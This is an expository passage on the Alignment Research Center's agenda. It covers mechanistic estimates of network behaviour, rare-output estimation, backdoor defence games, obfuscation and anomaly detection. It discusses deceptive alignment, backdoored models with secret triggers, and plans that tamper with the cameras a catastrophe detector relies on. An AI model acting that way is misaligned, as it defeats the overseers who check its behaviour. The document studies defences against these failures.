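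Even with the exact variance, an algorithm that treated the product as normal would estimate the network's average output as 0.40, when it is 0.20. The product's third cumulant is zero, so tracking it wouldn't help. Its fourth cumulant is 78, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. If the product had more inputs, the important terms would be of even higher order.

### One trained layer

The Alignment Research Center has worked on this kind of network, with a hidden layer much wider than the input. The goal is to match sampling for all output weights, on average over the hidden weights. Let f(x) be the value before the last non-linear function. Given the cumulants of f(x), an estimator could calculate the network's average output.

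ARC writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the n₀ inputs. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with n₀ᵈ entries, and the advice π consists of these tables. In the example above, nearly everything of interest would be in the degree-four table. The advice can be about as long as the list of output weights, so a wide hidden layer leaves enough room for the tables. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tables up to degree three together have about a million entries. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tables in parallel with gradient descent, so nobody would have to extract them from the finished network.

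The unsolved part is computing the cumulants from the tables. Each cumulant is an infinite sum, and each term multiplies entries from several tables and sums over the inputs that the tables share. For the variance, this means adding up squared entries. For the third cumulant, the terms link three tables in a triangle, and the number of arrangements grows quickly after that. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, brute force can calculate enough terms in the time available. If the hidden layer is large but not vastly wider, the estimator needs a faster method, including a way to identify which terms can be dropped. ARC reported substantial progress on this in 2025 but no solution, and warned that the finished algorithm might be complicated enough to run more slowly than sampling.

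Deeper networks, and networks with every layer trained, are harder still. Michael Winer later wrote for the Alignment Research Center that its researchers did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs advice about structure. He thinks that good toy examples would help a lot and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

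The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small transformers and recurrent networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Language models can easily do such tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first.

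In ARC's sense, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC judges the estimate either by comparing its squared error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation, or by surprise accounting. Surprise accounting is usually the harder standard to meet, and requires the total surprise to be no larger than the amount of optimization that went into the network, both measured in bits.

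A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time. At each step it multiplies its hidden values by a matrix, adds a multiple of the new number to each, and applies the ReLU. The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two hidden values and ten weights, and reads lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers also built a perfect version by hand. After it reads x₁ and x₂, its hidden values are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so whichever one is positive shows which number is smaller. For the list 3, 5, the hidden values are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second.

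The trained network does almost the same thing. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region it compares a multiple of x₁ with a multiple of x₂. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which multiplier is larger. In the other two, which lie along the line x₁ = x₂, the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes mistakes only when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as well.

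The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them have absolute value above 1, accounts for 14 bits. The comparisons in the first four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. Training probably had to produce those near-equalities to make the network so accurate, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

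The next network has 32 weights, takes lists of three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC saved work by treating some of the network's regions as approximately symmetrical, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure.

The approach breaks down for a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons that takes lists of ten numbers, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognizable function. One neuron stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if they were all negative). Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. A third calculates how far the latest number falls below the maximum so far, and two more do the same with one particular earlier position left out of the maximum.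 Leaving out a position helps identify the second-largest number, because the maximum changes only if the number left out was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that uses this idea for all ten positions. It needs 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

The trained network is only 95.3% accurate, and most of its other eleven neurons have many strong connections and no simple description. Even the descriptions of the five readable neurons are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors combine. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the accuracy, though it knows quite a lot about how the network works.

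Sampling a thousand random lists takes only about three million multiplications and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to match this mechanistically. A single mechanistic estimate could be close by luck, so ARC wants the error averaged over copies of the network with noise added to the weights or, better, over networks trained from different random seeds.

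In August 2026, Paul Christiano wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks," and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC had already explained the ten-weight network, so he presumably meant scalable methods that don't need a human to study each network. He doubted that other approaches to mechanistic interpretability could handle these models either.

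A commenter claimed to have calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, using code that is not public. The reported figure, 0.953019, matches the sampling estimate to all six digits. An independent sampling estimate would normally agree that closely only if it used more than a hundred billion lists. It seems more likely that both figures came from the same sampled lists, in which case the commenter's figure is not a mechanistic estimate.

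### Rare words from small language models

ARC's main experiment on language models is older than the matching sampling principle. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or Spanish words. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to measure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ by ordinary sampling.

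Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the target word more likely and then corrects for the bias. If an input is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution than under the original, producing the target word on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The first method uses gradients to find which tokens at each position make the target word more likely, and samples those tokens more often. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

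The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, its internal values. The simpler one treats the gap between the target word's score and the highest score as roughly normally distributed. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the 512 activations just before the model's final step for each of 65,536 inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part along one important direction and a remainder, and assumes that the two parts are independent. QLD can then combine every first part with every remainder, which makes about 4.3 billion synthetic examples. Its estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target word, which it can count by sorting, without checking every pair. If the two parts contribute equally to an event with probability 10⁻⁹, QLD needs about 30,000 runs to detect it, instead of a billion.

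Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. A score of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about eleven times too high or four times too low. These are the average scores over the eight input distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
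| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess is used in place of ordinary sampling, which would nearly always find no examples. QLD did better than the constant guess but worse than both kinds of importance sampling at every model size, and it had the best score in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. In the four-layer model, its score was within 8% of the constant guess on half the distributions. Giving QLD more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that the main problem is the presumption of independence. QLD would not count as mechanistic by ARC's current definition, because it assumes that activations outside its sample are made of the same parts as those in it.

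Wu and Hilton nevertheless want more methods that use activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare event. That search is hopeless for a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, although treating the hash as random gives an easy estimate. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Estimates from activations could also be useful in training, because reducing them might remove bad behaviour that nobody can trigger. Reducing an estimate from importance sampling amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

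### Does importance sampling really win?

The ranking depends partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest words and returned an estimate of zero, which gets an infinite penalty under Wu and Hilton's score. They avoided this by using the true probabilities to fit a correction formula to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

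They also proposed a new estimator that works on activations. It divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine probabilities of 1/10. The algorithm starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target word. It then makes slightly altered copies of these and repeats the process until some produce the word. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round.

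When the score penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. So without the correction formula, activation methods look considerably better than they did in 2024. Their errors are still large. Across methods and conditions, the spread of errors from word to word ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000.

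The new method fits a distribution to sampled activations, without examining how the network computes them, and assumes that the distribution's shape continues into the tail. Some of the activations it finds there may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not safety certificates, and nobody has tested whether the method works on modern large models.

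Angell and colleagues instead average over a model's random choices of words. They fix a prompt and estimate how often those choices lead to a harmful answer. Parulekar and Liu explain that this method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then reweights them, so it is importance sampling applied to whole answers. The method can estimate a small failure rate for each prompt tested, but it does not show how many other prompts are dangerous.

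### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, explained why he had become sceptical of its plans in a series of posts that includes *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He regards Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC because the method based on its ideas performed worse than the standard one. He worries more that useful questions are far harder than predicting one word. One such question is how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least a hundred words and end with a death threat. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi does not see how anyone could estimate their total probability. If the model can search the internet, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

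According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual reply is that an estimator needs to know these probabilities only as well as the model does. This might be enough to catch a model that is waiting for the right moment to cause harm, because such a model presumably has some idea of when that moment will come. But Matolcsi spent a year trying to work out what the reply meant in general, and could not. If it means extracting a belief that the model uses in its planning, he thinks that is a different problem, and that propagating distributions through a network does little to solve it.

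Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate, while an adversary looks for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high. Matolcsi finds this more promising, but the adversary would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs without knowing a single input that causes harm. The estimator would also have to stay accurate while training, in effect, searched for its mistakes. And for a model that causes harm only when given the factors of RSA-2048, even a perfect estimate would be so small that errors elsewhere would outweigh it. Jacob Hilton of ARC, replying to Matolcsi, said this last problem was among those that worried him most.

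### Inputs that we know only from examples

All these experiments used exactly defined input distributions. Real requests to a chatbot have no such definition, so even a perfect analysis of the model would leave something about them unknown. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. But the properties might well occur together, and since that depends on the people who write prompts, the model's weights may contain no information about it.

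ARC proposes learning about the data by sampling but about the model mechanistically. Winer explains this with inputs that come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We use the examples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the model's average output from the resulting distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever x exceeds 3. The failure rate is then 0.00135. With a large number T of examples, counting failures gives a squared error of about 0.00135/T, while estimating the mean first gives about 0.00002/T, roughly 70 times less. If the model fails only above 6, estimating the mean first makes the squared error more than ten million times smaller.

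The calculation relies on the distribution being normal. For a threshold of 6, it estimates a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹. A distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) gives 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 300,000 times more. This is a realistic concern because Parulekar and Liu found that a heavy-tailed distribution of this type worked much better than a normal one for the activations of their language models. A few thousand examples provide little information about the shape of the tail, which determines how often rare failures occur.

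It is also hard to say which facts count as facts about the data. A language model has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and no analysis of its weights could derive this from anything simpler. But if an explanation may start from such facts, there must be a reason it may not also start from the claim that the model always behaves well. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano answered that an explanation should start from the simplest facts about the data from which the model's behaviour can be derived. This excludes the claim that the model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself, but allows simple facts like "Obama follows Barack". ARC once thought it might also have to accept some purely logical facts without explanation, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, but Christiano now expects to explain everything that happens inside a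 well-defined computation.

This is a clearer position than ARC had in 2025, but ARC has barely begun to test it. Hilton conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem. Using a generative model to define the inputs only moves the problem, because someone then has to explain the generator, which was itself trained on real data. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the subject, though he thinks it now consists of well-defined technical questions. He trusts samples of the data because nobody has optimized users to fool us. That seems right for requests for homework help but not for jailbreaks, where people search for inputs that earlier samples lacked.

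### Would a mostly readable network be enough?

Ordinary training might produce networks much more orderly than the theory has to allow for. Suppose researchers found that 90% of the neurons in a large language model each had one main role. An obfuscated network would presumably not look like this. The finding would also be some evidence against Adolfi and colleagues' doubts that trained networks have a structure that makes circuits easy to find.

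But being able to read 90% of a network would guarantee nothing about the rest. That figure would be an average over the parts of a single network, and a failure does not have to be spread evenly over those parts. A mechanism that recognizes the factors of RSA-2048 could be tiny compared with a model of this size and fit entirely in the unreadable tenth.

Describing a neuron's main role also leaves out its smaller effects. In the 432-weight network, ARC could say what five neurons did but still could not estimate the network's accuracy, partly because the descriptions were only approximate. Gross and colleagues had the same trouble when they tried to turn an accurate account of a one-layer transformer into a short proof. In a large model, the small effects of far more neurons could add up, and we can't tell whether they do from each neuron's main role.

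## Can explanations be found at a cost close to that of training?

A safety engineer can use an explanation only if someone can find it. Random 3-SAT formulas of a certain density, for example, have short witnesses of unsatisfiability, but no known efficient algorithm finds them. ARC hopes to do better with trained networks because the process that produced them is known. An algorithm that built the explanation during training could use information that the finished weights no longer show.

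### Why the search might be affordable

Since at least 2022, ARC has regarded finding explanations as probably the main technical risk in its plan. That year, its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* listed three challenges: defining explanations formally, finding them, and using them to judge particular outputs.

The same post gives a reason to hope that finding an explanation takes about as much computation as training. Suppose that training meant trying every string of b bits as weights until one worked, which takes up to 2ᵇ attempts. If some explanation also fits into b bits, and a formal test can recognize it, then finding it by trying every string also takes at most 2ᵇ attempts. Real training changes the weights a little at a time, so the argument has to work step by step. Given a good explanation of the current network, a small change to the weights should require an equally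 small change to the explanation. ARC had not analyzed gradient descent but found it plausible that the argument would extend to it.

Explanations can be larger than the thing they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that fit into about 200 bits, but explaining why two patterns on the grid tend to appear together might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. ARC answers that an arrangement can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often. A given 5 × 5 arrangement appears at any one place in a random grid with probability 2⁻²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, so a grid of a billion cells starts with about 30 copies. A search that examines as many cells as the simulation does should therefore find the arrangement too.

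ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the network. At the time, it had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample.

### The "train and explain" principle

The Alignment Research Center turned this hope into a second version of the matching sampling principle in 2025. The main version promises only that good advice exists for all weights θ. The "train and explain" version says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E whose running time is at most a constant times T's. Both algorithms receive the same random seed s. T turns it into weights T(s), and E turns it into advice E(s). G has to meet the same conditions as before, except that the accuracy requirement is now

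Avg[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ(s, c))²] ≤ ε²·Avg[V(s, c)],

where Avg is the average over seeds s and contexts c, and μ(s, c) and V(s, c) are the mean and variance of the trained network's output over random inputs x.

Sharing the seed gives E a large advantage over anyone who has only the weights. Suppose T uses the seed to pick two large primes and stores only their product in the network, which then behaves unusually when its input contains one of the primes. Nobody can efficiently recover the primes from the product, but E can regenerate them from the seed and write them into the advice.

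If E takes as long as T, the total time doubles. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. The formal statement would still hold if E took 1,000 times as long as T, which would make the method useless for a leading model. It also allows a different E for each T without saying how a developer who has T would construct E, so this version, too, is partly a claim that such an E exists.

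Because the error is averaged over seeds, G can meet the standard even if it is badly wrong about a rare training run. Suppose one seed in a million produces an engineering assistant whose every suggestion is catastrophic, while the assistants from all other seeds fail once in a thousand suggestions. With time for 100 runs of the network, the inequality allows an average squared error of about 10⁻⁵. If G outputs zero for the catastrophic assistant, that adds only 10⁻⁶ to the average, so G can still meet the standard, although a tester would detect the problem with a single run. However, the inequality has to hold for every ε, and with time for more than about a thousand runs, this mistake alone would exceed the allowed error.

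### Trusting the advice

As in the main version, G does not check its advice. ARC accepts this partly because the inequality already guarantees accuracy, on average over training runs, for the advice that E actually produces. The other reason is the problem of an unlucky choice of weights, described earlier, though E can now observe how T makes the choice. Suppose T tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. E can then write "best of a million" into the advice. If the averages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, G can raise its estimate by 4.9σ, which typically leaves an error of about a quarter of σ. G would have to repeat the million trials to verify the claim.

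This is reasonable for developers who run E themselves to understand their own model, but it is much weaker as evidence for anyone else. A checker can verify a certificate for an NP claim no matter who supplies it, whereas false advice could make G underestimate a failure rate without any warning. An outside auditor would have to trust that the developer ran the right E on the real training run, or repeat the whole run.

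### Recording structure before it is hidden

The strongest reason for watching training is indistinguishability obfuscation, which can hide how a program works without changing what it computes. Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that if a model could be obfuscated this way, analyzing its finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

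Whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should include it too, whether the fact is that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer or that a certain kind of position in Go calls for a certain kind of move. If the model later used such a fact in a harmful plan, the estimated probability of catastrophe would reflect that, even if no human knew the fact. Winer agrees, "very loosely", that this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. He expects that, for economic reasons, developers would use the second model to align the ordinary network and then deploy the ordinary one.

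The reply works well for a training algorithm that builds a readable network and obfuscates it as a last step, because E has the readable version and the random bits. It is less clear whether the reply works if no readable version ever exists. Gradient descent could reach a tangled solution through millions of small steps, none of which adds a recognizable part. ARC's step-by-step argument requires the explanation to change as gradually as the weights do, but a pattern that builds up over many steps might make sense only once most of it has formed. The explanation would then have to change all at once.

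Training might also select for concealment, because ARC plans to train the model to lower G's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose E is a good explaining algorithm for T. Training the model to lower estimates based on E's advice is a new training algorithm, T′. Under the principle, T′ has some good explaining algorithm, but it need not be E. If developers then trained against estimates based on the new one, they might need yet another. They need a single recipe for explanations that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower the resulting estimates, and the principle doesn't guarantee that one exists.

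In other cases, the training record lacks the decisive information. Someone who plants data in a training set may have used a secret key to produce it, and E would have the data but not the key. Winer explicitly excludes data poisoning from his argument that nobody has optimized the data to fool us.

Sometimes there may be no record of a model's training. David Matolcsi asked what ARC would do if a company were only fine-tuning a base model it had trained in 2024. He understood ARC to believe that this could make the plan fail, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch. Anyone who downloads another developer's weights would have the same problem.

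How much this matters depends on how much structure ordinary training hides. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes some encouraging evidence from October 2026. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, studied a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, and estimated that about 70% have just one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The model had not changed, so much of its earlier opacity must have come from poor tools. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless main meaning could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another.

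### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a defender can do without any record of training. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and almost normally on other inputs. In general, no efficient method can tell from a model alone whether it has a backdoor. The paper therefore gives the defender the easier task of judging whether one particular input is the trigger while the model is in use.

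The game concerns a class F of functions that output 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to tell which, given a complete description of the function. The results are therefore worst-case in D, f and f*, but average-case in the trigger.

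Defence is possible only because the trigger x* is random and the attacker chooses f before learning it. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that disagree on a single input and use either one as the original, so the defender could only guess. Now suppose x* is random but the attacker knows it before choosing f, and each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose the f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at another random input, which removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost certainly see a random function of this kind and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

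A defender with unlimited computation can win with probability 1 minus a constant times VC(F)·ε, or ½ by guessing, whichever is higher. No defender can do better, except for the constant. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

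The defender wins by relearning the function. It predicts the answer on the suspect input from a fairly small sample of the given function's outputs, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function, the defender flags the input. Most of these samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the vote usually matches f's answer. If VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, samples of about 200,000 outputs are enough to win at least 98% of games.

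The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. An efficient learning algorithm can replace it, so any class that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The converse is false, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. Almost any two functions drawn from this table differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f* and the defender wins, but no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example without the table.

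### A defence that reads the mechanism

With decision trees, a defender can do better than relearning the function. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which one it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree reads on the suspect input and flag the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

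Consider trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and let ε be 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches one of these leaves with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of inputs. That fraction can be at most ε, so k + k* is at least 40. The original tree does not depend on the trigger, so k is almost certainly below 20, and k* must then be above 20. An alarm at depth 20 will therefore be wrong in only about 0.1% of games.

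Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it depends on how the function computes its output on the input being checked. They suspect that similar defences exist for other classes. But looking for rare internal events is not always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a much simpler formula on only one input, even though each gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula would expose the rare event, so a defender might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

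For polynomial-size circuits, an attacker can keep every polynomial-time defender from doing noticeably better than a coin toss, even when f* differs from f on only one input. This result assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The paper leaves open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth.

The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* therefore suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender receives a record of the attacker's computation. This would be a formal counterpart to observing a model's training, but the post proves no results about this version.

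Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. ARC compares the deceptive model to f* and a trustworthy one to f. A small ε is realistic in this comparison, because if the two models often disagreed on training inputs, training would remove the deception. The random trigger is unrealistic, because a deceptive model would misbehave when its own reasoning indicated that training was over. ARC concedes that the relearning defence probably exploits this flaw in the analogy. A model retrained from scratch might also be deceptive, for the same reasons as the first. A mechanistic defence could transfer better if it detected the part of the model that determines whether it is in training, but ARC knows of few examples of mechanistic defences.

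### Short programs that regenerate a network

ARC has not settled on a format for the advice that E should write. Winer's best guess is that it should be a form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This is a poor measure of structure because a random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, even though the only important fact about it is that it's random. Sophistication is a better measure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a random member.

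Suppose a table of a million weights is the product of a random 1,000 × 10 table and a random 10 × 1,000 table. It is extremely unusual compared with a million independent random numbers, but typical of such products. A short program can describe the set of these products, and 20,000 random numbers then specify this one. An estimator that works on average for such products could be expected to handle this table, although the table would be a very bad case for an estimator designed for independent weights. Winer hopes to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones in this way.

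The definition has to take running time into account, as AlphaZero illustrates. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned several board games by playing against itself, with no training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program means training AlphaZero again, which is far too slow for an estimator. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of this short program followed by a series of others, each longer and faster than the one before. Such a series would resemble a record of training, since both describe ways for the network to come about. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand this connection.

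In a simpler proposal by the Alignment Research Center, π is a program much shorter than θ that rebuilds θ quickly and then runs it. G checks that π does this and then applies an estimator to π. The estimator needs no advice when its input is incompressible. The hope is that any structure that would mislead the estimator would also allow π to be compressed further. G could partly check this advice, unlike the claim that the weights were the best of a million. However, ARC said it was unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed program as quickly as training finds θ.

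In 2026, ARC pointed out a further problem with the proposal. A network might first apply a one-way function to its own weights and then use the result in the rest of its computation. The result could be highly structured even if the weights looked random, so compressing the weights would miss that structure. Winer calls ARC's thinking on the whole subject half-baked and attributes this to the lack of a fully understood example.

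### What should the explanation cover?

Matolcsi objected in 2025 that a search for explanations could run out of computation before it reached anything relevant to safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its limited computation to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which played no part in the model's behaviour, and there are countless facts like this.

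Rewarding only explanations of good performance causes the opposite problem. A concealed aim may not improve the model's performance in training, and describing it may not simplify the rest of the explanation, in which case the search would not be rewarded for finding it. Matolcsi thought ARC needed a rule that reliably includes concealed aims but excludes the many other details that also make no difference to performance, and he could not see where such a rule would come from. Defining a catastrophe and working backwards from the detector might focus the search, but ARC had no method for this. Also, much of a language model's training consists of predicting text, so the explanation would have to begin there, long before anyone could ask about particular actions.

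Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan no longer needs such a rule. The advice should capture all the structure that training puts into the model, whatever purpose that structure serves. A model with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which G would use to answer typical questions about the model. The explanation would omit unstructured details, and G would compute more of them as its computing budget grew. A question that takes n bits to specify might need another n bits of advice.

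One must still choose which facts about the outside world to cover. Christiano wants to learn whichever facts are needed to predict the model's training loss, and expects these to include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

This meets the objection as Matolcsi stated it. If E records every structure that training adds, it will include a concealed aim without anyone having to identify that aim as important. But this also makes the task much larger, as Christiano acknowledges, because ARC now needs to explain all of the model's learned structure rather than selected behaviours. And because ARC's standard of accuracy averages over questions, a missed aim that affects one question in a million would show up only at very small ε.

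### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. The bet on tractability is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it. He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand too.

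Matolcsi offered a possible exception, the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In 2025 he wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, yet he and his colleagues at ARC had found no simple argument for it. Mathematics is also a favourable sample, because people tend to work on phenomena they have some hope of understanding, whereas gradient descent does not select for networks that people can understand.

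Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained networks automatically and efficiently, even those trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to make accurate estimates, including answers to questions that sampling cannot settle. Matolcsi says people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance when he worked there, while he put the chance at roughly zero.

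Christiano also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the bet fails, ARC will find out within six to twelve months of his return in 2026. One sign of failure would be an explanation method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training as models get larger. He says ARC is prepared to give up any such method.

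## Can an explanation show that a model behaves well for the wrong reasons?

So far we have assumed that the catastrophe detector C is always right. If the model can produce catastrophic outputs that C fails to detect, even a perfect estimate of C's average output leaves them out. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses an explanation of a model's normal good behaviour to flag inputs on which the output looks good for some other reason.

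### A diamond that only looks safe

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) In his example, a security system protects a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what several cameras will show over the next hour if the system carries out a given plan, and we want to use its predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The cameras will show a diamond if the real one is still there, but also if a robber has tampered with the cameras or left a good fake. The model may well represent the difference internally, since predicting the footage depends on what happens in the vault, but its output is the same either way.

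Suppose C examines only the footage. Of 1,000 plans, 990 keep the diamond safe, six lose it in full view of the cameras, and four lose it while tampered cameras hide the loss. A perfect estimator of C's average output would return 0.6%, while the true rate of loss is 1%. If developers then trained the planner until the estimate fell to zero, the estimate would be the same whether the six visible failures had become safe plans or plans that tamper with the cameras.

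A detector with more sensors is harder to fool, but a capable planner could still try to fake the evidence the detector relies on. Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, describes the same difficulty for an AI assistant. The assistant should make the world better in its user's eventual judgement, but not by influencing the user to judge the world favourably. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

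### Looking for the usual reason

The procedure starts with trusted data, meaning cases where we are confident that nobody tampered with anything. We find an explanation π of why the model so often gets a good result on these cases. When a new input gets an equally good result, we check whether the arguments in π also explain that result, and we flag the input if they don't. In the vault example, a good result is a prediction that the diamond stays on camera. For other models, it could be a low loss or, as in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a high score from a separate model that grades outputs.

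In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC compared mechanistic anomaly detection to factory inspection. A factory can reject widgets whose measurements are far from the average without knowing what makes a widget bad. The method similarly looks for anomalies in a model's reasoning instead of its inputs or outputs. It should flag an input based on whether the model handles it in a new way, not on whether the input looks strange.

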